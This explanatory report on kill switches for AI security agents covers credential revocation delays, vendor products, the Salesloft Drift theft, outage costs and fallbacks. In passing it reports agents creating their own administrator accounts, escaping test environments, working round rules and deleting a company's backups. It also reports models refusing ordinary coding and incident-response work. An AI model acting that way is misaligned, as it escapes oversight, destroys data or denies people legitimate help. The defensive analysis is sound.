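Several security companies now sell what they call a kill switch. On 1 September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, which monitors AI agents and restricts what they can do. The company added an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The table gives CrowdStrike's own claims.

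| Function, as the vendor describes it | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Stop a running agent at the gateway | Available |
| Stop it on the endpoint, meaning the laptop or server where it runs | "Soon" |
| Block it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines | Available |
| Cut its access to the company network | Available |
| Record every action in an audit trail | Available |

At launch, CrowdStrike could stop an agent only at the gateway, although it advertises the ability to terminate one "where it runs". DQ Channels lists endpoint termination as the next stage. If an agent has already started a script on a laptop, a stop at the gateway may leave the script running. The gateway is also new, and in September CrowdStrike was still describing it as a future feature.

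The relaunch block is also limited to the machines the administrator selects, so an agent that can start a copy on another machine may return. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no stopping time and doesn't mention queued jobs, sub-agents or credentials. Customers should assume they have to deal with those themselves until CrowdStrike shows otherwise.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* summarises the somewhat different powers that other vendors claim. Straiker's product can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security says customers can disable one agent without disturbing other AI work. CrowdStrike requires an authorised administrator to trigger the stop, while Trust3 AI's switch can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. An automatic stop is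 faster, but it depends on the score being accurate, and an attacker who can lower the score can switch off a healthy agent.

None of these claims comes with independent test results, so a buyer can't yet tell which product stops agents most reliably, but can ask where each one acts. A product that works at the gateway and the network may suit a containment agent fairly well, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs also needs a way to stop it on the machine itself.

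Parnes, whose company Mitiga also sells security products, raised a different objection with Cybernews. He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. This is a fair criticism of any kill switch, and the problem is worse when several agents share one account, because nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, which would help a good deal because an officer could stop the agent responsible and leave the others running.

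## How quickly can credentials and sessions be revoked?

Disabling an agent's account doesn't always end its access. The agent may already hold an *access token*, a credential, usually short-lived, that gives it permission to use a service. Many services keep accepting a token until it expires.

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which reports a security company's tests of Microsoft's identity service, explains why an agent may keep its access after its account is disabled. Entra ID digitally signs each access token it issues. When an agent presents its token to a mail service, for example, the service checks the signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself, without contacting Entra ID. If the duty officer disables the account at 02:15 and the token expires at 03:10, the agent may be able to read mail for another 55 minutes.

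Microsoft's command to revoke a user's sign-in sessions doesn't close this gap by itself, though administrators can easily think it does. The command acts only on *refresh tokens*, the longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The agent can't get another access token after that, but the one it already holds may keep working for up to 90 minutes unless the service receives a separate warning.

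### How long each credential lasts

An agent may hold several kinds of credential at once. Most of the figures below come from Microsoft and from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives the range of lifetimes for temporary credentials, and *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024) gives the lifetime of a refresh token. API keys and certificates have no standard lifetime because each issuer sets its own.

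| Credential | Usual lifetime | How to revoke it | When the revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key: a fixed secret that a program sends with each request | Often unlimited | Delete it at the service that issued it | Usually at the next request |
| Signed access token | 60 to 90 minutes at Microsoft, or up to 28 hours with revocation signals | Send the service a signal, if it accepts them; otherwise wait | Within minutes with a signal; otherwise when the token expires |
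| Refresh token | 14 days or more at Microsoft | Revoke it at the issuer | At the next renewal; access tokens already issued keep working |
| Temporary cloud credential | 15 minutes to 36 hours at AWS | Add a rule that denies everything to older sessions | Within a few minutes |
| Browser session | Up to 12 hours is common for the AWS console | End the session at the service itself | Anything from seconds to the end of the session |
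| Certificate | Hours to years | The issuer lists it as revoked, or the service stops trusting it | When the service next reads the list; at expiry if it never does |

A long-lived credential can be quicker to revoke than a short-lived one. A service normally looks up an API key each time a program uses it, so deleting the key works almost at once. Services normally accept a signed token without looking it up, so it keeps working until it expires. But a forgotten copy of an API key may work for years.

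Shared credentials also make it hard to suspend a single agent, because deleting a shared key stops every program that uses it. An officer who wants to suspend one agent may have to shut down others too, and will probably hesitate. Okta, which sells identity products, surveyed 306 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and 21 per cent said their organisations govern agents' access through shared credentials or broad service accounts.

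### Revoking sessions at AWS

An administrator can disable AWS temporary credentials by removing all their permissions, because AWS checks permissions at every request. The credentials themselves remain valid, which is why AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says they can't be revoked once issued, even though AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them.

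Programs on AWS usually work by assuming a *role*, a named set of permissions, for a limited time. When an administrator revokes the role's active sessions, AWS attaches a rule that denies every action to any session that began before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. The extra 30 seconds catches sessions that start while the rule is spreading through AWS's systems.

The rule doesn't affect sessions that begin later. If the agent can still assume the role, it can wait half a minute and start a new session. The administrator has to remove the agent's right to assume the role before revoking the old sessions. Browser logins have the same problem. AWS warns that a user whose account has been disabled can keep assuming new roles through an open session on its access portal until someone also removes the underlying access.

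Revoking a role's sessions also interrupts everyone else who uses that role. To avoid this, an administrator can deny access to only one named session. This works only if each agent has its own name and the denial is explicit. Removing permissions from the agent's role isn't always enough, because a storage folder can have its own rule that grants the agent access.

### Short lifetimes, live checks and pushed signals

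The simplest way to shorten the gap is to issue tokens that last five minutes instead of an hour. Microsoft tried this "blunt object" approach and gave it up because it made services less reliable and more annoying to use "without eliminating risks". Annoyance matters less with agents, but the reliability problem remains. A thousand agents that each use five services would need 60,000 renewals an hour with five-minute tokens, compared with 5,000 with hour-long ones. As with a short lease, a ten-minute failure of the identity service would also cut off every agent, including containment agents.

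Short lifetimes also move the risk to whatever renews the token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, points out that long-running tasks may outlive their first access tokens and so need a secure way to refresh them. Anyone who steals the refresh token can keep getting new five-minute tokens. OpenAI recommends issuing short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one service, and keeping longer-lived ones hidden from the model, as the NCSC's proxies do.

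#### Asking the issuer

OAuth, the standard most services use to let one program act in another on somebody's behalf, includes a procedure called *introspection*. The service sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still valid. If the service does this for every request, a revocation takes effect at the next request.

Introspection requires an extra exchange of messages for every action, and a failure at the issuer stops everything that depends on it. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that so many checks would be too expensive and wouldn't scale. A service can reduce traffic by storing each answer for a minute, but then it may accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

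OAuth also has a revocation procedure, which lets a program tell the issuer that a token should no longer be valid. The issuer doesn't notify the services where the agent uses the token. Services that rely on introspection detect the revocation the next time they query the issuer, but those that only check the token's signature never do. Engineers once proposed a published list of revoked tokens that services could download regularly, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

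#### Telling the services

The third remedy is for the issuer to notify services as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework sets out how organisations send each other these notifications, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the ones about sessions and access. Microsoft based its version, *continuous access evaluation*, on CAEP. When an administrator disables a user's account, resets the password or revokes the refresh tokens, Entra ID notifies the participating services, which then reject that user's tokens even if they haven't expired.

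Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay at four services by sending a request every ten seconds until one failed. SharePoint and Teams usually cut access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes, even after an explicit revocation. Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination and treats them as rough indications.

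Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33, or about 4.5 per cent, showed support for these signals. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Intune, which manages a company's devices, showed no sign of support. A security agent may well need access to both, and a stolen token that lasts an hour would be especially dangerous in either.

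The program that requests a token also decides whether the token will respond to the signals. A thief with a stolen refresh token can therefore request an ordinary access token, which the signals won't revoke. Fabian Bader, a researcher whose work ERNW cites, found that some ordinary tokens stopped working early after an administrator disabled or deleted the account, though he ran only one series of measurements. His result is still a reason to both disable the account and revoke its sessions.

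Tokens that respond to signals can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft assumes that a signal will end them when necessary. If no signal comes, someone who steals a token can use it for about a day longer. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens, and an administrator can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

This system does less for agents than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers software identities only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, and it excludes *managed identities*, which Azure creates and manages for programs. Microsoft also says that software using the system can receive tokens that last 24 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that an August 2026 post on Microsoft's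 community site advertised "instant revocation" for software identities. ERNW's timings were for user accounts, so they can't confirm that claim.

ERNW found that when a company's rules accepted tokens only from certain network addresses, all four services immediately rejected a token from elsewhere in every measurement. Such rules often get in the way of employees, who travel, but they suit a containment agent, which can work from the same address for years. A copied token would then fail on a thief's computer even if nobody had detected the theft. The rules do not stop an agent that misbehaves from its usual address.

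#### Changes that take longer

Putting an agent into read-only mode by removing it from the group that can make changes can be slow. Microsoft warns that a change in group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint. Administrators can make the new rules apply immediately by also revoking the user's sessions.

Restoring access after a mistake also takes time. If the agent from the 02:15 example disables a travelling employee's account and the officer immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. The employee may be unable to read mail until about 02:55.

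An administrator can also disable agent identities across the whole company, but Microsoft cautions that Security Copilot agents and other products might then fail or fall back on older kinds of software identity that are harder to see. In an emergency the fallback is worse, because the officer could believe the agents are off while they keep running under other identities.

### When authority passes through several companies

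Suppose a company's containment agent requests a log search from an agent at its cloud supplier, and the supplier's agent sends the addresses it finds to a third company's agent to be identified. Each handover can create a new credential, and each company controls only the credentials it issued. The first company can stop accepting requests from its supplier, but it can't revoke the token that the third company gave the supplier.

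South finds that current OAuth standards work well within one *trust domain*, such as a company whose systems all rely on the same identity provider, but may fall short when agents work across several. When agents pass work along a chain, there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step, so the last agent may have more permissions than its part of the task requires.

Revocation is even harder when an agent acts under an employee's identity. The agent's actions appear under the employee's name in the logs and in the other companies' services, so the officer may have to lock the employee out to stop the agent. South recommends replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and proves that it acts for the employee.

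Within AWS, a company can already trace an agent's access through a chain of roles. When the agent assumes its first role, the company can attach a *source identity* to the session. Nobody can change that value afterwards, and AWS carries it into every later role the agent reaches from the first. A single rule that denies the source identity therefore cuts off the whole chain. The session name is a poor substitute because it can change from one role to the next.

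AWS also lets customers grant a supplier temporary access to their resources and end it immediately, which interrupts whatever the supplier is doing. But according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, a customer can't revoke access that somebody approved from the account's root user, its most powerful login. A company should therefore find out before an emergency who approved its suppliers' access.

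Neither feature works outside AWS, so revocation between companies usually depends on people contacting each other. Suppose three suppliers each need 30 minutes to act on a request. If each one acts before informing the next, the last credential stays valid for 90 minutes, and tokens already issued keep working until they expire. If the first company contacts all three at once, the delay falls to 30 minutes. This requires a current list of every company in the chain, including those its suppliers brought in.

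### Counting the exposure

The total exposure is the time from the first misuse of a credential to the moment it stops working:

*exposure = detection + decision + propagation + residual validity*

Detection lasts from the first misuse to the alert, and decision from the alert to the order. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach the issuer. Residual validity is how long a service still accepts the token after that:

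*residual validity = the shorter of the token's remaining life and the service's checking interval*

The checking interval is how often the service checks a token with the issuer or receives revocation updates. If the service does neither, a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

Suppose a thief copies an agent's access token and refresh token and makes 20 requests a minute. The thief renews the access token just before the company revokes the refresh token, so the last access token still has its full lifetime left. The numbers in this table are invented, and times are in minutes.

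| Situation | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Residual | Total | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long token | 5 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 76 | 1,520 |
| Five-minute token | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 420 |
| Five-minute token, automatic decision | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 220 |
| Hour-long token, checked at every request | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 320 |
| Five-minute token, a day to detect | 1,440 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1,456 | 29,120 |

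Automating the decision removes nearly half of the remaining actions once token lifetimes have been shortened, but it would remove only 13 per cent with hour-long tokens. Shortening the lifetimes first keeps the company from taking on the risks of an automatic stop for very little benefit.

If the thief copied only the access token, the token's lifetime limits how many requests they can make. An hour-long token allows at most 1,200 requests, and a five-minute one at most 100, however slowly the company reacts.

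Revocation speed can matter very little when detection is slow, as the last row shows, and slow detection seems to be common. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) summarises a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security products. Fewer than one in five organisations noticed their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended access while it was happening, and detection often took a day or longer. The survey also found that 42 per cent had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, so many credentials probably remain available to steal long after anyone needs them.

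A rate limit is another protection that is easy to add. If the service accepted only two requests a minute from the agent, even the hour-long token would allow no more than 152 requests. But the number of requests is a rough measure of harm, because one may be enough to export a whole customer database.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot for corporate websites, against many companies. Customers of Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, had connected it to their other systems, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift stored the tokens for those connections. Anyone who had the tokens could read the records without using the chatbot, so switching it off would not have stopped the thieves.

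*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, from the law firm McDermott, reports that attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. Google found that the theft of Salesforce data began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August (Krebs on Security, 2025). CPO Magazine reports that up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected.

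Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) dates Salesloft's confirmation of the breach to 19 August, so deciding to revoke the tokens and doing so may have taken about a day. Almost all the delay was in detecting the breach. The thieves may have finished before the revocation, since the last theft that Google dated took place two days earlier.

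Shorter-lived access tokens would probably not have helped much in the Salesloft Drift token theft. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves also took refresh tokens, which would have let them keep renewing their access until someone noticed.

Revoking the Drift tokens also didn't disable other credentials in the stolen records. The thieves searched those records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Each victim had to find and replace its own exposed credentials.

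In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their existing tokens, but didn't mention that anyone had stolen them. A customer could reasonably have treated the notice as routine maintenance. Google published its warning on 26 August, so for six days some customers had no obvious reason to look for stolen AWS keys.

Salesloft at first believed the theft affected only customers who used Salesforce. According to The Stack, Google announced on 28 August that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Wiz, a cloud security company, dates that access to 9 August, a day after the first theft from Salesforce. Replacing only the Salesforce connection was therefore not enough, and Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

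Revoking so many tokens at once also disconnected Drift from Salesforce for customers whose data nobody had accessed, and they had to set up the connection again. Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for add-on software, and Google disabled the link between Drift and Workspace. This disruption is acceptable for a sales chatbot, but if a supplier of containment agents had to revoke all its customers' tokens on the same day, several hundred companies would lose part of their defences at the same time.

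### How many organisations could do it in an hour?

Only 6 per cent of organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, according to Gravitee's press release *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (9 November 2026). The market research company Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders for Gravitee in October, across six sectors including banking, healthcare and government. Of these, 600 were in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom.

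Gravitee has a commercial interest in this figure, because it sells software for managing agents' identities and permissions and the survey finds that such management is lacking. The press release also doesn't give the wording of the question. Some respondents may have thought it meant disabling one account, while others may have thought it meant removing the agent from every service it can reach, which takes much longer.

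Okta's survey gives a more favourable picture. Its respondents, all security executives, answered by June, and 26 per cent said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes. Only about 14 per cent of all respondents were in the United States, compared with two thirds of Gravitee's. Security executives may know their procedures better than other technology leaders do, or they may judge them more generously. Both surveys relied on respondents' estimates rather than timed revocations, so the true share is uncertain, but even on Okta's figures most organisations would need longer than a few minutes.

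Gravitee also reports that 58 per cent of respondents had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Even if that group includes all of the 6 per cent who can revoke access within an hour, at least 52 per cent of respondents have faced such an incident and apparently can't act that quickly. The problem could extend to other companies, since 40 per cent connect their agents to agents at other organisations. Only 27 per cent define who is accountable along the chain.

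Just 17 per cent give each agent its own identity, as the NCSC advises, and this may explain part of the delay. With separate identities, responders don't have to search for the agent responsible, though a signed token doesn't expire any sooner.

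## What does the organisation lose while the tool is off?

Alerts and intrusions continue while a containment agent is off. Analysts can do most of the agent's job, but more slowly. The agent can isolate an infected laptop seconds after an alert, whereas an analyst has to read the alert, judge whether it is real and sign in to another program. That delay makes up much of *C*, the loss from having the tool off. Staff need to know *C* when they decide whether to stop a tool before checking an alert.

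### How a backlog grows

If *a* alerts arrive each hour and people can clear *s* of them, the number waiting after *t* hours is

*backlog = (a − s) × t*

Suppose 60 alerts arrive each hour and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, so five analysts clear 30 an hour. The figures in this table are invented. The last column assumes the agent stays off and analysts take the oldest alert first.

| Situation | Alerts per hour that need a person | Cleared per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for the next alert |
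|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five analysts | 60 | 30 | 240 | 8 hours |
| Eight analysts | 60 | 48 | 96 | 2 hours |
| Five analysts, with fixed rules that close 24 alerts an hour | 36 | 30 | 48 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Eight analysts and the same rules | 36 | 48 | None on average | Short, except in busy spells |
| Five analysts, while an attacker sets off 60 extra alerts an hour | 120 | 30 | 720 | 24 hours |

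The backlog remains after the agent is switched back on. If the agent clears 60 alerts an hour alongside the five analysts, the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour, so the 240 waiting alerts take another eight hours to clear.

The total time that alerts spend waiting also grows with the square of the outage's length. It is *(a − s) × t² / 2*, which comes to 960 hours for an eight-hour stop with five analysts and 240 hours for a four-hour one, so halving the outage removes three quarters of the waiting. A ten-minute suspension adds only about 25 minutes of waiting in total, so an analyst who wants to pause the agent for a quick check has little reason to hesitate unless an intruder is active.

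Most alerts are harmless, and the damage depends on how long the few real ones wait. With five analysts, a real alert that arrives four hours into the outage waits another four hours for review. In June, the agents at OpenAI created their own administrator accounts in 22 minutes. Analysts working through a backlog should start with alerts about administrator accounts, backups and stolen credentials, even though an intrusion may begin with something that looks minor.

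### A stop that the attacker wants

An attacker who can't take control of a containment agent may still be able to get it suspended. They might email the company crude malicious instructions, wait for a monitor to flag the agent as having read them, and break in elsewhere while the agent is off, ideally on a Friday night. They could then set off harmless alerts to bury the real one, as in the last row of the table.

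The company can make it less rewarding for an attacker to trigger a shutdown. Read-only mode leaves the attacker a smaller gap than a full stop, and so does a fallback that starts as soon as the agent is suspended. Responders should also treat an unexplained stop as a possible first step in an intrusion, and check what else changed on the network in the minutes around it. They should tell only the people who need to know that the agent is off.

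### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A supplier can also withdraw a tool when the customer has found nothing wrong with it. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). British customers lost access without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

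Most of the dates below come from *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

| Date | Event | Days without access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 worldwide | |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for everyone | 0 |
| 14 June | More than a hundred technology and security executives ask the government to lift the ban | 2 |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return for selected government organisations | 14 |
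| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms; customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry get it back soon afterwards | 19 |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) collected reactions from the first days of the suspension. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a security advisory firm, said many companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, test defensive workflows and learn what such models could do. She thought the suspension would cut into the short time defenders have to prepare before attackers make full use of similar tools. In their letter, the executives complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

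The executives and their advisers wanted the models back but gave no count of flaws missed or hours lost. They mainly described losing a way to search for weaknesses and experiment. That loss is real, because a flaw nobody finds for 19 days stays open to attackers throughout, but it is less urgent than losing a tool that contains intruders. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it.

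Scenarica's *the kill switch*, a personal newsletter and not a strong source, says that users moved to older, less capable models. Anthropic argued that its older Claude Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerability that had led to the order and produce the same exploit. If Anthropic was right, a security team that switched to Opus 4.8 lost less than the executives' letter implies. But one vulnerability is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.8 would handle the rest of the team's work.

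Fable 5 also came back with new Anthropic safeguards that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that the safeguards restricted ordinary coding tasks too. A security team that gets a suspended tool back should repeat its own tests before relying on it, because the tool may now refuse work that it used to do.

Nineteen days would be a very long time for a containment agent to be off. At 30 alerts an hour, the backlog in the first row of the table would reach 13,680 alerts. Overtime can cover one night, but a company that expects to lose its supplier for weeks needs extra staff or another tool.

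### The model on Hugging Face's own machines

A defender can lose the help of AI tools during an emergency even when nobody has suspended them. While Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models refused to help, so its staff ran an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and use, on their own machines. Such refusals are hard to avoid because an investigator has to give the model real attack commands and ask what they do, and an attacker might ask the same thing.

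The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, said afterwards that defenders need "near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes". Hugging Face promotes open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The case shows that a local model can be useful in a real intrusion, but not that it works as well as a commercial one.

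Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, since hosting AI models is its business. An ordinary company that waits for an intrusion before choosing a model, finding a computer powerful enough to run it and learning how to use it could easily lose a day. A local copy also keeps stolen passwords and customer records in the evidence inside the company and, according to Mondaq, is harder for outsiders to switch off because it runs on the customer's own equipment.

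### Choosing a fallback

A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the AI tool is off. It helps only if it doesn't have the fault that made the company stop the tool, so the duty officer needs to know how each fallback could share that fault.

| Fallback | Preparation it needs | Fault it may share with the stopped tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | A call-out list, regular practice at working by hand, and accounts that the agent can't disable | They may rely on the agent's summaries, or on alerts that the agent has altered |
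| Fixed rules | Staff write them in advance, test them on old alerts and keep them up to date | They may use the same faulty data, and the agent may have written or changed them |
| A second supplier's model | A contract, working credentials, permission to share data and tests on the company's own alerts | The same harness, permissions and planted instructions, and perhaps the same cloud or government |
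| A local model | Suitable hardware, a checked copy of the model and staff who can run it | The same harness and planted instructions; it may also be less capable |
| Read-only mode | Separate permissions for reading and for making changes | Nearly everything, because it is the same tool |

The usual advice to companies worried about a suspension is to keep a second supplier. Gartner's *First Take* recommends a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design, in which business processes keep running if one supplier has to go offline. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says companies should first list the processes that depend on AI, the suppliers behind them and the data and systems connected to them. He expects smaller companies to be more exposed, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Guccione sells security software, but the list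 costs little to make and is useful in any emergency.

In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to another US company, and then to a Chinese model, so switching off one model may not stop a rogue agent. If a supplier has failed, this kind of automatic switching keeps the defence working. But if an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's memory, it could restart the attacker's work on a new model. The officer therefore has to be able to turn off automatic switching.

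A second American supplier also offers limited protection against orders from the American government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them more widely. A company that fears another order like the one in June would be safer with a local model.

The company in the backlog table could manage a stop of a few hours with eight analysts and a set of fixed rules. Read-only mode would also help if the company trusts what the agent reports. None of these three measures depends on another AI supplier, and staff can practise all of them.

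In November, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own AI agents after the July intrusion (*US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, Hindustan Times). Four unnamed sources said that banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. One of them said that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A single anonymous source can't show how common such tests are, or whether the backups work. But the choice of functions is sensible, because criminals would benefit from a gap in fraud detection or financial-crime reviews.

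### Failing open and failing closed

A bank that stops its fraud-detection agent has to decide what happens to payments while the agent is off. When a control stops, it *fails open* if the things it was checking go ahead unchecked, and *fails closed* if they have to wait.

An AI tool that scans incoming email might fail open, so staff would still receive messages while it was off, including any from an attacker. A tool that approves unusual logins might fail closed, which would stop an intruder with a stolen password from signing in from a new place, but would also lock out an employee on a business trip.

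Failing open makes sense when an interruption would do more harm than a missed attack, and failing closed makes sense when one missed attack could be disastrous. Many functions can fail partly open. A bank whose agent is off could let small payments to familiar recipients through and hold large payments to new recipients for a person to check. It would still lose some money and annoy some customers, but much less than if it treated every payment alike.

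The agent's own permissions should almost always fail closed, even if the service it provides fails open. The company may let email through unscanned while the scanner is off, but it should still revoke the scanner's credentials. Staff who set both with a single "fail open" option could leave a suspect agent with all its access.

### Plants and hospitals

Security specialists use the term *operational technology* for computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as factories, power stations and hospitals. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) lists the close connections within power grids and financial systems among the difficulties of shutting down AI abruptly. In a factory, a shutdown may endanger people nearby.

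Industry has used emergency shutdowns for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. These systems put the equipment into a safe state that engineers chose in advance. A kill switch for an AI agent usually has no such plan, so it stops the agent and leaves every valve and pump as the last command set it.

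Equipment is in a safe state when it can't hurt anyone, which often isn't the same as being off. Closing the fuel valve makes a gas burner safe, but the pump that cools a hot chemical reactor has to keep running. A ventilator has to keep a patient breathing whatever happens to the hospital's network.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology. They advise operators to keep people in charge of oversight, build in failsafes and cover AI systems in their incident response plans. A failsafe here means that the AI can stop working without stopping a critical process. A plant can check this by asking whether its operators could run it safely overnight without the agent and its network connection. If they couldn't, the plant depends on the agent for safety, and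 it needs to remove that dependence before anyone relies on a kill switch.

Suppose a hospital's containment agent is holding back ransomware, software that locks data and demands payment, when it mistakenly isolates the computer that relays alarms from patients' heart monitors. If the duty officer stops the agent everywhere, the ransomware may reach the laboratory and the pharmacy. If the officer leaves it running, it may isolate something else that patients need. The best choice is probably to stop the agent from acting on clinical equipment but let it keep protecting office computers. Nurses would watch the monitors in person until the relay is working again.

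The hospital can make that choice only if it has already separated the two powers and listed the machines that nobody may isolate without asking a clinician. Wards also need to be able to work on paper for a few hours, and the security team needs the phone number of someone on duty who knows the equipment.

### Prevention or shutdown?

Because an organisation loses so much when it stops a defensive tool, some in the industry want companies to focus on never having to. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made this case in a blog post on 23 November. He argues that trust comes from building systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). Garman compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort after the ordinary brakes and steering, according to Hindustan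 Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. He also wants developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

His best argument is how quickly an agent can do damage. TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point* describes an agent that deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. No duty officer could have stopped it in time. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the backups, the company would have kept them however slowly anyone reacted.

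Garman says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person who operates it, and often far fewer. This rule is less useful for containment agents. A security analyst can already disable accounts and isolate servers, so an agent with an analyst's full permissions could still paralyse a company. An hourly limit on isolations would do more to prevent that. AWS sells the kind of infrastructure Garman wants customers to build on, though that doesn't make him wrong.

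TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, objects that a broad shutdown would halt everything that shares the agent's infrastructure. The executive would rather revoke one agent's access to one system. OpenAI also advises this narrower kind of shutdown, so the objection applies only to broad shutdowns.

The security company Check Point prefers redirecting an agent to stopping it. According to a summary by the Finnish technology site ETN, Check Point tested software that compared each step an agent planned with the agent's original task, blocked dangerous steps and suggested a safe alternative. This prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no protection. ETN gives no figures, and Check Point ran the experiments in a research setting,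 so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform.

Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) announces a product that works similarly. Its maker claims that simply blocking an agent can lead it to try something riskier. This fits what happened in July, when agents with impossible tasks looked for ways round the rules, but the announcement includes no test of the claim.

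Redirection works best on an agent that is too eager to finish its job, which Check Point considers by far the more common problem. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, Check Point agrees that software should stop it immediately. Redirecting a hijacked agent could help the attacker, because each explanation of a refusal reveals a little more about where the limits are. A duty officer at 02:15 may not know whether the agent is overeager or hijacked.

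The main reply to Garman is that prevention has already failed at companies with plenty of money and expertise, as when test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet. Controls with no known failures may also be weaker than they look. Axios reports that METR attacked Anthropic's system for three weeks and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

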